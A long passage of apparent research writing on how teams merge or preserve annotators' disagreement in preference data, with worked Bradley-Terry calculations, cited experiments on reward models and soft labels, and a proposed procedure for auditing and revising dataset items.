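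Guerdan and colleagues suggest letting raters select every answer they find reasonable. In their study of five commercial AI models as judges of toxicity, the usual method of choosing a judge picked one that performed 34% worse than the one their approach selected. But asking which responses are acceptable also loses information, because a developer may still want to know which of two acceptable responses people like better.

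### Does filtering contested pairs help?

The most direct evidence for filtering comes from *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Wang and colleagues trained the same kind of reward model on differently filtered data and tested each model on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 comparisons, each with one designated correct response.

| Training data | Overall | Easy chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
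| Filtered | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |
| Pairs with wide disagreement kept | 92.7 | 97.8 | 84.2 | 94.2 | 94.6 |
| Those pairs and all annotations kept | 92.3 | 98.6 | 82.2 | 93.2 | 95.0 |

Filtering helped most with hard chat and reasoning. This is plausible, since some of the discarded votes were presumably mistakes, and a team that wants a model to tell correct mathematics from incorrect has good reason to remove them. But the differences are small. Keeping only the closest three annotations instead of all of them changed the score by as much as removing 42 training prompts that overlapped with the benchmark, which lowered it from 93.7 to 93.3. The team considered that drop minor.

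RewardBench also can't show what is lost by filtering, because it gives no credit for recognising that people would disagree. Seven months later, *HelpSteer3-Preference* said the benchmark was no longer relevant for the best reward models. One reason was that the correct and incorrect responses to some mathematics problems gave their final answers in different formats, so a model could learn to tell them apart by format.

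Other evidence for filtering is less direct. In early experiments for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), mixing pairs with opposite preferences led reward models to rely on superficial features such as text format. This could happen if one annotator rewards detail and another rewards brevity, because the model gets no consistent signal about length and may rely on other cues. The team also found that recording the basis for each preference improved AI-generated labels and helped avoid such conflicts. This suggests that some opposing votes are compatible once the model is given the standard each annotator applied.

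*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) uses a simulation to support filtering out ambiguous comparisons. The simulation replaced between 10% and 80% of the comparisons with ambiguous ones, in which the chance of preferring one response was between 40% and 60%. The more it replaced, the worse the resulting choices became. But the total number of comparisons stayed the same, so the experiment shows that a model learns more from clear comparisons than from ambiguous ones. It doesn't show that a team with a fixed dataset should delete the ambiguous ones.

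*Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) likewise found that reward models gain more from "robust" preferences than from ambiguous ones. Its measures of robustness include how often a model ranks a pair correctly during training and how much the model's error on that pair fluctuates. A pair can be difficult for a model even if every person agrees about it, so removing pairs that are ambiguous by these measures isn't the same as removing disputed ones.

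Some teams check the labels with a second reward model. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) did this for several preference datasets and found a noticeable number of pairs in which the model scored the rejected response higher. It treats these pairs as potentially mislabelled. Some probably are, but the standard reward models that Zhang and colleagues tested couldn't distinguish contested pairs from agreed ones. A filter based on such a model may remove a reasonable preference because the model gives longer answers higher scores.

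Instead of deleting a pair that annotators disagree on, a dataset can keep the split in the label. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares reward models trained on majority labels with others trained on soft labels, and the better choice depended on the test. For MultiPref, majority labels gave higher accuracy on RewardBench (75.9% against 71.7%) but lower accuracy on PPE-P (57.1% against 59.3%).

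## How would an approval loop change what a reward model learns?

A reward model learns from the share of labels that favour each response. The way a team merges its votes changes that share, and so does an approval loop. For Bradley-Terry models, a little algebra shows by how much.

If rA and rB are the rewards for two responses, the model predicts

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

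With no gap the probability is 50%, with a gap of 1 it is 73%, and with a gap of 3 it is 95%. Training adjusts the rewards to make a total loss as small as possible. Each label adds −ln(the probability the model gave to the response the annotator chose), so a choice with a predicted probability of 95% costs 0.05 and one with 5% costs 3.00. If a share q of the labels favour A, and the model's probability for A is P, the average loss is

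−q ln P − (1 − q) ln(1 − P)

This is lowest when P equals q, so the best-fitting gap is ln(q / (1 − q)).

Suppose a dataset contains many similar pairs, in which A is always the more detailed response and 60% of people prefer it. If the team keeps every vote as a separate label or uses soft labels, the model learns a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. If three people vote on each pair and the team keeps only the majority's choice, A wins 64.8% of the pairs (0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4) and the gap grows to 0.61, even though people's preferences are the same.

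| How the team gets its labels | Labels for A at 60% support | Reward gap | Labels for A at 80% support | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps every vote | 60% | 0.41 | 80% | 1.39 |
| Majority of three | 65% | 0.61 | 90% | 2.15 |
| Majority of five | 68% | 0.77 | 94% | 2.79 |
| Keeps only pairs on which three people agree | 77% | 1.22 | 98% | 4.16 |
| Every label becomes A | 100% | no limit | 100% | no limit |

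Keeping only unanimous pairs multiplies the original gap by exactly three, because the odds change from 0.6 : 0.4 to 0.6³ : 0.4³.

If every label becomes A, there is no best gap, because a larger one always lowers the loss slightly. A gap of 5 leaves an average loss of 0.007, and a gap of 10 leaves 0.00005. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, note that the loss may have no minimum, and add a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared rewards. The gap for unanimous labels then stops at 3.9 with λ = 0.01 and at 2.1 with λ = 0.1. For the unmerged 60–40 votes, the same penalties give gaps of 0.40 and 0.34. The penalty setting therefore largely determines the gap learned from unanimous labels, but has much less effect on the gap learned from the votes, which mostly reflects what people prefer. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time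 Steerable Reward Models* (2026) calls the drift towards probabilities of 1 a common failure of Bradley-Terry models and uses a different penalty to limit it.

### Who prevails inside the loop

A loop that ends in unanimity may end on A only some of the time. Let h(p) be the chance that it ends on A when support for A is p. Across many similar pairs, the share of labels for A is h(p), and the model learns a reward gap of ln(h(p) / (1 − h(p))). The loop's effect depends on how its reviewers reach agreement, because that determines h.

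| How the disagreement ends | h(p) | Reward gap at 60% support |
|---|---|---|
| A randomly chosen last reviewer decides | p | 0.41 |
| The majority of three wears down the minority | 3p² − 2p³ | 0.61 |
| A lead reviewer decides, and prefers A | 1 | no limit |
| A lead reviewer decides, and prefers B | 0 | no limit, in favour of B |

If a randomly chosen last reviewer decides, 60 of every 100 pairs end up labeled A and 40 labeled B, the same split as asking one person about each pair. The split is also the same if dissenters always give in to the annotator's first label, or if a coin toss settles every disagreement between two reviewers. A loop therefore doesn't necessarily distort the average reward.

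But this kind of loop still loses the disagreement about each pair. Imagine two sets of 100 pairs. In the first, 60% of people prefer A in every pair. In the second, everybody prefers A in 60 pairs and B in the other 40. After the loop, both sets contain about 60 unanimous labels for A and 40 for B. The first-round votes of three reviewers would have shown splits on about 72 pairs in the first set and none in the second. This matters to a developer because a better model could probably learn to recognise what distinguishes the 40 pairs in the second set, while there may be nothing to find in the first.

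If the majority always wears down the minority, the loop gives the same labels as a majority vote. Real majorities don't always win, so let w be the chance that two reviewers prevail over one. Then

h(p) − p = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)(3w − 2)

When A is the more popular response, the loop increases its lead if w is above two thirds and shrinks it if w is below that. With 60% support for A and w at one half, h is 57.6% and the gap falls to 0.31. A team could estimate w by counting how its split votes ended.

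A lead reviewer with a consistent preference has the largest effect. If a single lead prefers brief answers, every pair's final label is B, and the model learns that brief answers are better even though 60% of people disagree. Adding leads reduces this effect only gradually. With ten leads drawn at random, each deciding a tenth of the pairs, there is still about a one in six chance that six or more prefer B.

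### When a larger gap changes the answer

When RLHF trains the AI itself, the usual objective is the average reward minus β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the AI's answers have moved from those of the model it started as. A small β allows it to move further. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) gives the formula that links the reward to the trained AI's probabilities. Subtracting it for two responses gives

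new odds of A over B = old odds × exp((rA − rB) / β)

The table shows how often the trained AI would give response A if A and B were the only possible responses and it gave each half the time before training.

| Labels | Reward gap | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every vote | 0.41 | 60% | 69% | 98.3% |
| Majority of three | 0.61 | 65% | 77% | 99.8% |
| Majority of five | 0.77 | 68% | 82% | 99.95% |

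With β at 1, the AI reproduces the split in its labels. With β at 0.1, it gives the detailed answer nearly every time, even if the team kept every dissenting vote, so preserving disagreement in the data isn't enough to preserve it in the AI's behaviour. If a system generates several answers and picks the one with the highest reward, the size of the reward gap makes no difference.

The size of the reward gap between A and B matters when the reward has to compete with something else. Suppose a developer gives B a bonus of 0.5 for being quicker to read. With a gap of 0.41, B wins by 0.09, but with the majority-vote gap of 0.61, A wins by 0.11. If a loop turned every label into A and only the penalty kept the gap from growing past 3.9, no reasonable bonus would make B win.

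A careful developer could notice this and increase the bonus. If a loop inflated every gap by the same factor, a different β or bonus would correct for it. It's harder to correct for gaps that grow by different amounts. Suppose 95% of people prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one and 60% prefer a detailed answer to a brief one. If every vote is kept, correctness adds 2.94 to the reward and detail adds 0.41, about a seventh as much. With majority votes of three, they add 4.92 and 0.61, a ratio of about eight. But if the loop always ends on the more popular response, the labels for both kinds of pair are unanimous, so correctness and detail add the same amount. If the rewards for separate features add up, an incorrect answer would then need only two stylistic features that 60% of people prefer to beat a correct answer without them, compared with eight if every vote were kept.

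A loop can even change which response the reward model ranks highest. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if a Bradley-Terry model is trained on all pairs equally often, it ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that here means the average chance of winning a comparison. Suppose 100 doctors rank three answers to the ibuprofen question: a dose alone, a dose with advice to check with a pharmacist, and a referral without a dose.

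- 50 doctors rank them dose alone, dose with advice, referral.
- 10 rank them dose alone, referral, dose with advice.
- 40 rank them dose with advice, referral, dose alone.

The dose alone wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the other two responses. The dose with advice wins 40% against the dose alone and 90% against the referral, an average of 65%, so a model trained on every vote gives the dose with advice the highest reward. If the majority always prevails in the loop, the dose alone wins all its comparisons and comes first. Majority votes of five are enough to reverse the order, with the dose alone winning 68% and the dose with advice 65%, but majority votes of three are not.

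It isn't obvious which ranking is right. A majority prefers the dose alone to either alternative, but only ten doctors rank the dose with advice last, while forty rank the dose alone last. Both are reasonable ways to count votes, but a team that lets its dissenters tire chooses between them without meaning to.

### What experiments have measured

The argument so far is arithmetic and assumes that the reward model learns one gap for all similar pairs and fits it well. A large model could instead memorise individual pairs. Even a loop with h(p) = p would then push every gap upwards. The direction of the effect does match Zhang and colleagues' finding that combined labels made Bradley-Terry models more confident.

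*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest experiment on how trained AI models behave. The team had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate AI responses to prompts about gender, using five-point scales for toxicity and four other qualities. Each of the 1,761 prompt-response pairs had 3.1 raters on average, and their ratings differed about 85% of the time. The team then made five training sets from the toxicity ratings, each handling disagreement differently, and trained seven open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on each set. GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of the trained models' answers from 0 to 1.

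| How the training set handled disagreement | Average change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Kept all ratings | −0.242 |
| Averaged the ratings, rounded to the nearest category | −0.229 |
| Used the most common rating | −0.158 |
| Used one rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Kept only items on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries a useful signal, because keeping all ratings reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. But the table shows that averaging performed about as well as keeping all ratings, even though it leaves one number per item and no record of dissent. Using every rater's opinion therefore seems to have mattered more than keeping those opinions separate.

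Using one rater's rating corresponds to the loop with h(p) = p. In the simple model, this should produce the same average gap as keeping all ratings, but in practice it reduced toxicity much less. Noise is one likely reason, since a single rating per item provides about a third as much information. An approval loop has the same weakness, however many approvals it records for each final label.

The result for majority voting is also hard to interpret. Three people choosing among five ratings will often give three different ones, and the team broke ties at random, so many "majority" labels were one randomly chosen rater's rating. That may be why the two methods scored so similarly. The result for unanimous items may have been poor simply because only about 260 of the 1,761 items would have passed that filter. An approval loop would have kept all 1,761 and made them look unanimous.

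The experiment also differs from the calculations in that it used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the AI on preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model, so there were no reward gaps to compare. Lower toxicity is also a different goal from reflecting what people think. A model could become less toxic than most of the raters wanted and still count as a success by this measure.

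Another of the team's experiments is relevant to loops with a lead reviewer. Models trained on women's toxicity ratings were slightly less toxic than models trained on men's, by 0.035. For emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than models trained on conservatives', and models trained on White raters' feedback scored 0.046 higher than models trained on Black raters'. So the choice of lead reviewer can affect the model, though raters within each group disagreed widely and these differences are smaller than most of those in the table. A single reviewer's tastes may also be further from the average than a whole group's.

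Studies of text classifiers suggest that restoring the dissent may change a model's confidence more than its choices. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) compared models trained on majority labels with models trained on soft labels for hateful and offensive posts. On posts at the boundary between the two categories, accuracy was 59.5% with majority labels and 60.5% with soft labels, a difference that could easily be chance. But average confidence in wrong answers on these posts was 0.71 with majority labels, 0.65 with soft labels, and 0.50 for a model that predicted each annotator's label separately. We would expect something similar in a reward model, because in the Bradley-Terry calculation, keeping the minority's votes shrinks the gap between two responses' scores without changing which is higher.

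Keeping dissent in the labels can also have drawbacks. In Bazaid and Zubiaga's study of Arabic comments, soft labels brought predictions closer to the annotators' judgments on contested comments but further from them on unanimous ones. The models also marked more comments as contested than the annotators had.

None of these studies trained a model on the output of an approval loop. A direct test would train one reward model on the first-round votes and another on the final labels for the same pairs, then compare their gaps on new pairs with known support. It should also include a third model, trained on one randomly chosen first-round vote per pair, to separate the effect of the loop from the effect of having fewer votes.

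### Scoring a response with a range

Siththaranjan and colleagues study a broader problem they call hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input. In their example, a company trains a chatbot to help students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns to leave the grants out, which slightly helps most users but badly hurts the rest.

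Keeping every vote wouldn't solve this, because a comparison records which response somebody prefers but not by how much. Suppose 80% of users each lose one point of benefit from reading about the grants and 20% gain ten. The average user gains 1.2 points, but 80% of the votes are against the information, so the model learns a reward gap of 1.39 against it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. They also warn that giving extra weight to whoever feels most strongly could be dangerous.

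Distributional preference learning predicts a distribution of rewards for each response, like the later models by Zhang and colleagues. It represents this distribution as either an average and a spread or a set of probabilities for several reward levels. The distribution can reflect differences in people's goals as well as their tastes.

They tested the method on a dataset in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful of two responses and others the more harmless one, and they trained the model without marking which labels were which. They then measured how often each reward model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on "jailbreak" prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. The cautious versions scored each response near the bottom of its predicted range of rewards.

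| Reward model | Labels | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Average and spread | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Average and spread, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Reward levels | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Reward levels, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

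Predicting a range to reflect people's disagreement didn't help by itself. Both new models preferred harmful answers more often than the standard model until the researchers used the bottom of the range.

The method detects disagreement when similar pairs have opposite labels, so it doesn't need several votes on the same pair. It could therefore still work after an approval loop in which a random final reviewer decides each label. If one lead reviewer settles everything consistently, similar pairs all have the same label and the method can't detect the disagreement.

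For the version with an average and a spread, Fang and colleagues later showed that comparisons alone can't determine how wide the spreads are, because doubling every average and every spread leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged. They solve this by also asking whether each response is above a low and a high quality threshold. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 2, and 84% of people place a response above the first and 16% above the second. If opinions follow a bell curve, the response must have an average reward of 1 and a spread of 1.

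With these extra labels, the method beat the alternatives on four datasets with diverging preferences, but the labels came from other reward models and AI judges, so the spreads may partly reflect those systems' judgments. People could also supply such labels, for instance by judging each response separately, as Chua and colleagues had them do. A reviewer's first-round "approve" or "reject" is also a judgment against a threshold. Once a loop has turned every vote into an approval, the votes contain no information about the average or the spread.

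### A reward model for each group

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) tried to identify the groups behind the disagreement. Before doing so, they tested a single reward model, using GPT-4 to play annotators from two groups with different tastes. When the groups were the same size, the model predicted one group's choices 70.4% of the time. This fell to 48.8% when the other group had twice as many annotators, and to 42.0%, which is worse than guessing, when it had ten times as many. The training data still contained the minority's labels, but the model could give each response only one reward.

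Their solution starts with several reward models. It assigns each annotator to the model that best predicts that person's choices, retrains each model on its own annotators, and repeats the two steps until the groups stop changing. The AI's training then concentrates on whichever group currently has the lowest reward. In one test, the resulting AI beat the untrained version 57.5% of the time by the majority group's standards and 60.0% by the minority's. An AI trained with a single reward model on the ten-to-one data beat it 55.1% and 45.1% of the time. The test had only 50 prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge, so small differences mean little, but the gain for the minority is large.

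This method requires a record of who gave each label. It would fail even if the loop kept the overall ratio of A to B, because the final labels don't show which reviewers tended to vote together.

*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) found that it also struggles with small groups. In the paper's experiment, most people wanted positive film reviews and a minority wanted short ones. The minority had to be about 20% of the population before its results approached the majority's. Each group's reward model learns only from that group's labels, and its error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels. If 500 of 10,000 labels come from the minority, the minority model's error could be more than four times the majority model's.

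Their alternative uses all the data to learn features that matter to everybody, such as clarity, and uses each group's own labels only to weight those features. It won up to 20% more often than MaxMin-RLHF, although the analysis assumes the developer already knows who belongs to which group.

Even with better estimates, we would still have to decide whether to prioritize the least satisfied group. MaxMin-RLHF does so regardless of the group's size or what it wants. That seems fair when the group is low-income students who need to hear about grants, but less so when it is people who want the AI to insult others.

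### Somebody has to choose

A developer might argue that tracking disagreement doesn't matter because a deployed AI has to follow one policy. When someone asks about ibuprofen, it either gives a dose or doesn't. Chakraborty and colleagues used a separate reward model for each group, but they still aimed to train a single AI for everybody.

No amount of annotation will remove the need to choose how much each person's votes should count. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says in a chapter on this kind of training, "The Bradley-Terry model does not solve preference aggregation." The model converts votes into rewards, but it can't determine how to weight them.

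But the need to choose is a reason to keep the votes. If developers know that 40% of doctors object to giving a dose, they can follow the majority, add a warning, or find out whether the objectors have seen something the others missed. They have no reason to consider any of this if they see only unanimous labels. In effect, the choice was already made during annotation, and it may have depended on which reviewer gave up first.

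One policy can also allow for more than one answer. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) describes models that present a range of reasonable views, models that users can steer towards a particular perspective, and models whose answers vary in the same proportions as a population's. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts personalisation as a form of steering. For the ibuprofen question, the AI could give the dose and add that some doctors would want the patient to speak to a pharmacist first. Matching the population's proportions would suit an AI that simulates answers to an opinion survey, but it would be a bad idea here because whether a patient was told the dose would depend on luck.

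These options don't cover every case. If 40% of people think an AI shouldn't explain how to do something dangerous, explaining it and mentioning their objection won't satisfy them. The developer then has to overrule one side, and the first-round votes at least show how many people that side includes.

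## How can items be corrected without losing the dissent?

A team can repair its items and still keep the votes that a loop would replace. This takes little extra work if the team decides before it starts what to write down. Various teams followed parts of this procedure in 2026:

1. Try the instructions on pilot items, and rewrite them until the remaining questions are about the items and not the rules.
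2. Collect first-round votes, and lock each one before the reviewer can see anyone else's.
3. Log every revision with the objection that prompted it, and keep the old draft.
4. Have all the reviewers vote on the new draft, and ask those who changed their minds why.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, mark any item that still divides the reviewers "unresolved".
6. Freeze the release.
7. Send a random sample of it to a fresh blind panel, and publish the panel's votes beside the earlier ones.

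### Settling the instructions first

Ke, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?*, refined their guidelines before collecting the labels they would keep. To compare AI annotators with people, they built seven collections of 1,500 items each, some of text and some with images. Ten professional annotators first labelled about 50 items from each collection. The team gathered the annotators' questions about categories and borderline cases, gave everyone the same answers and rewrote the guidelines. Five of the ten then labelled each item without seeing one another's labels.

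People still disagreed. In the six collections where kappa applies, it ranged from 0.39 for a two-way judgment about disease and privacy to 0.84 for sorting billing scenarios into 31 categories. Ke and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreement to hard items. That is plausible, but one label from each of five people can't show whether an item was hard or someone had a momentary lapse. Repeating some items later, as Bazaid and Zubiaga did, would help.

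Pilot votes shouldn't count towards the final agreement figures, because the annotators have since discussed the items and the rules have changed. For *EvoCowork*, the people who graded AI agents' work scored eight practice outputs together and discussed the wording of the grading rules. The team then discarded those scores.

### Keeping the first votes independent

*EvoCowork* also shows how to report agreement on the tasks themselves. Two members of a three-person panel reviewed each of 96 sampled tasks, and each submitted a verdict before seeing the other's. They gave the same verdict on 92 tasks, and the third member decided the other four. Alpha was 0.86, calculated from the verdicts submitted before the third member's decisions.

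The panels consisted of authors and contributors, although nobody reviewed a task they had adapted. They reviewed only 96 of the benchmark's 240 tasks, and one in eight of those needed repair. If the other 144 are similar, about 18 of them still have a fault.

An audit can lose this independence after the reviewers have voted. *Turkish MMLU Pro* (Bayram, 2026) added five options, borrowed from other questions, to each of 12,000 Turkish multiple-choice questions. A borrowed option can also be correct, especially when the question asks which option does *not* belong. Two reviewers checked 200 questions. The first found more than one defensible answer in 47, and the second found more than one in 31 and left 25 unresolved.

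Corrections to the second reviewer's answers drew on the first reviewer's answers, so Bayram warns that the final answers are not independent measurements and that calculating agreement from them would be circular. Suppose two reviewers differ on 30 of 200 questions, and the second then switches to the first's answer on 20 of them. Agreement rises from 85% to 95%, although neither reviewer has made a new independent judgment.

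We know about the problem because the correction log kept the original answers. Of its 1,054 entries, 800 only mark missing fields. The original files also showed that a script had produced the second reviewer's ratings of all 1,000 borrowed options, rating every one a valid and plausible wrong answer. Bayram discarded those ratings and couldn't establish whether either reviewer had used AI. A vote record should therefore include the reviewer's code, the time, and any tools the reviewer used.

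### Logging revisions and changes of mind

For each revision, a team should keep the old and new text, the objection, and a note of whether the edit changed the question, the answer or the scoring. It should do the same for items it drops. *MISLEADQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) did this for a set of questions that test whether misleading passages make AI models give wrong answers to questions they otherwise answer correctly. Two AI models screened 1,100 candidate questions, and at least one model flagged 266. A human reviewer then recorded a decision and a reason for every flagged question, keeping 155, excluding 64, and setting aside 47 for revision or further checking. The team later withheld those 47 too.

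Users can learn several things from these counts that they couldn't learn from the finished dataset. The reviewer overruled most of the flags, and both models flagged the same question in only 91 cases. The main part of the dataset lost 41 of its 1,000 candidates, while a supplement about conditions, such as whether a film's release date refers to the download or the disc, lost 75 of 100. However, one person made the decisions on the flagged questions, so users can't tell from the log whether a second reviewer would have agreed.

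When reviewers change their votes, the form can ask why and offer four answers: "The edit fixed the problem," "I had misread the item," "A colleague's reason convinced me," or "I still object but can live with it." The team should count the last answer as a standing objection. If a colleague's reason convinced the reviewer, the team should add that reason to the item or the instructions. Annotators should answer the same question after changing a label at a reviewer's request.

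### Leaving some items unresolved

In a separate *EvoCowork* review, people sorted AI agents' failures into categories. They could also answer that the automatic check had found no real error, or that the evidence didn't settle the question. The team kept these two answers apart because an undecided case might still be an error.

Totals also need to account for unresolved items. Bayram's second reviewer judged both the original answer and a borrowed one defensible in questions that represent 6.3% of the dataset, and left another 8.0% unresolved. These percentages are weighted because the audit deliberately included extra negatively worded questions. By that reviewer's judgments, the share of questions where both answers are defensible could be anywhere from 6.3% to 14.3%. Treating the unresolved questions as sound would give 6.3%, and excluding them would give 6.8%, but both figures hide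 most of the uncertainty.

People can use an "unresolved" label to avoid the work of repairing an item. A team can limit this by requiring at least one attempt at repair and a stated reason for leaving the item unresolved, such as a missing fact or a lasting difference of judgment. Zhai and colleagues attached such reasons to the HLE questions they labeled uncertain.

### Checking after the freeze

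Wang and colleagues froze their dataset before auditing it. They chose 150 of the 959 main questions before annotation started, and gave each to two of six annotators who had taken no part in writing the questions. Both annotators passed 149 of them. They disagreed on the last one, and a third person confirmed that it was faulty because the question named Jamie Elliott, the passage named James Harry Elliott, and it wasn't clear that they were the same man. The team left the original votes and the faulty question unchanged.

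Correcting only the faults found in the sample would make the audit misleading. At the same error rate, about five of the 809 unsampled questions also have a fault, and these would remain after the team repaired the one it found. It is better to report the fault, correct it in a new numbered version and look for similar ones.

If we treat the sample as a simple random one, one fault in 150 is compatible with a true rate as high as 3.7%, or about 35 of the 959 questions. The annotators came from the authors' research group and were told to assume that the source facts were correct. Their 149 passes are good evidence that the questions follow the intended design, but weaker evidence that outside specialists would accept every answer.

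The audit can turn into another approval loop if a team keeps revising the dataset and hiring new panels until one is satisfied. The last panel's result then has the same weakness as a last-round approval. The team can avoid this by publishing every audit.

### The ibuprofen item again

The ibuprofen item from the beginning would leave a different record under this procedure. The panel's votes here are as invented as the doctors.

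| Stage | Record |
|---|---|
| Instructions, version 2 | Approve if you would be content for this patient to receive this answer. Use your own judgment, even if a guideline differs. |
| Draft 1, first-round votes | Ames: approve. Bell: reject, medical history missing. Cole: reject, no dose before a consultation. |
| Revision 1 | Adds "I have no other illnesses and take no other medicines" to the question, to meet Bell's objection. The original question becomes a separate item, whose answer asks for the missing history. |
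| Draft 2, second votes | Ames: approve. Bell: approve, the edit fixed the problem. Cole: reject, same objection. |
| Revision 2 | Adds "If the pain lasts more than a week, see a doctor" to the answer, to meet Cole's objection. |
| Draft 3, third votes | Ames: approve. Bell: approve. Cole: still objects but can live with it. |
| Outcome | Unresolved after the maximum of two revisions. Two approvals, one standing objection. |
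| Release 1.0 | Draft 3, with all earlier drafts and votes. |
| Fresh blind panel | 13 of 20 approve. Of the seven who reject, five want a consultation first and two want a lower dose. |

A user sees Cole's standing objection and a panel estimate of 65% support, with a 95% interval from about 43% to 82%, instead of three approvals out of three. Five doctors who had never heard of Cole raised the same objection, so it was unlikely to be a slip or a personal quirk.

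A developer could leave this item out of a test that needs one right answer, or train on the 65% as a soft label. Both options preserve Bell's correction and the question as people usually ask it.

### Training on the votes

The simplest perspectivist method trains a model on soft labels with a cross-entropy loss:

loss = −Σ p(c) ln m(c)

Here p(c) is the share of annotators who chose category c, and m(c) is the model's probability for c. With two categories, this is the same loss as in the reward-model calculations. It is again lowest when the model's probabilities match the annotators' split.

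A soft label depends on how the team converts the votes. With plain shares, a 3–2 vote and a 12–8 vote both become 60%. *Perspectives in Play* (Muscato, Passaro and colleagues, 2025) uses a softmax function, which makes each category's share proportional to the exponential of its score. If the scores are raw vote counts, 3–2 becomes 73% and 12–8 becomes 98%, so adding raters makes the same split look more decisive.

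Soft labels describe the group but not its members. To predict individuals, a model can have a shared part that processes the item and a separate output for each annotator. Training adds up each output's errors over only the items that annotator labelled. Cole's output might learn to reject answers that give a dose, while Ames's learns to accept them.

Separate outputs become impractical with thousands of annotators who each label a few items. Another kind of model represents each person by a list of numbers, called an embedding, and combines it with a similar list for the item. Xu and Jurgens find that the most successful models use partial pooling, which means they also use information from other annotators. Suppose Cole has rejected four of five answers and the average doctor rejects 30%. If the model gives the average the weight of ten votes, it estimates Cole's rejection rate at (4 +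 3)/(5 + 10), or 47%. This protects against reading too much into five votes, but it also makes Cole look more conventional.

Jury learning uses predictions of individual votes to let a developer choose whose judgments decide. Suppose the model predicts that 75% of general practitioners and 25% of pharmacists would approve the ibuprofen answer. A jury of eight practitioners and four pharmacists would approve it by seven to five, while a jury of four practitioners and eight pharmacists would reject it by seven to five. The developer still has to choose the jury, but others can see that choice and argue with it. (The distributional reward models described earlier predict a spread of scores without identifying whose they are.)

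Muscato and colleagues compared soft labels with two ways of predicting the majority label, one of which first predicted each annotator's label. They used two language models on four tasks: detecting hate speech, abuse and irony, and identifying an article's stance. In all eight comparisons, soft labels brought predictions closest to the annotators' split, but gave the highest accuracy in only three.

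One of the tasks used ConvAbuse, a set of conversations between people and chatbots from the 2023 Learning with Disagreements competition, part of a series on predicting annotators' differing judgments. The results on it were mixed:

| Training on ConvAbuse | Accuracy, RoBERTa | Distance from annotators' split, RoBERTa | Accuracy, BERT | Distance from annotators' split, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
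| Majority labels | 83.0% | 0.138 | 82.1% | 0.245 |
| Soft labels | 85.1% | 0.127 | 78.9% | 0.195 |

The largest improvement, on hate speech, may overstate the benefit of soft labels. They raised RoBERTa's macro-F1, a score that gives both categories equal weight, from 48.6 to 72.3. But a model that called every post harmless would get 47.8, which is what BERT got with majority labels. The models trained on majority labels had apparently learned almost nothing about the rare category, and better training might have closed much of the gap without soft labels.

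Models that predict individual annotators' ratings are less accurate for annotators who often disagree with the others. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets, including three from the 2023 competition. They measured how often each annotator disagreed with the others on the same texts, and how well the algorithms predicted that annotator's remaining ratings. For each standard deviation increase in disagreement, the squared error rose by 0.025 times the squared width of the rating scale (95% interval 0.016 to 0.033). On a scale from 1 to 5, that would increase a typical error of 1 point to about 1.2.

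Some of these annotators may hold unpopular opinions, and others may be careless. Both groups would disagree with the rest, but only the careless annotators would be unpredictable in principle. The study can't separate the two groups. Still, if a developer adds dissenters to a simulated jury, the model may give them more conventional opinions than they have.

### What more votes cost

If a share p of people support an item, the standard error of an estimate from n independent raters is

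√(p(1 − p)/n)

Ke and colleagues spent $4,078 on 52,500 final labels and the pilot, or about 8 cents per final label. An expert who earns $60 an hour and spends five minutes on an item costs $5 per judgment. For 1,000 items with 60% support, the costs would be:

| Raters per item | Standard error | Cost at 8 cents | Cost at $5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.35 | $160 | $10,000 |
| 5 | 0.22 | $400 | $25,000 |
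| 20 | 0.11 | $1,600 | $100,000 |

Halving the standard error takes four times as many raters. With five raters, the less popular view wins the vote 32% of the time. With twenty, it wins 13% of the time and ties another 12%. Many projects can afford twenty simple labels per item, but few can afford twenty expert judgments.

A team can save money by starting with two raters and adding 18 more only when the two disagree. Suppose 800 of 1,000 items have 95% support and 200 have 60%. The first pair will split on about 172 items, so the team needs about 5,100 judgments instead of the 20,000 it would need to have 20 raters judge every item. But the pair will agree on 104 of the 200 contested items, and these will look settled, so the team should also send some of the items the pair agreed on to more raters. When it estimates support for the split items, it should use only the 18 new votes, because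 it selected those items for having one vote on each side.

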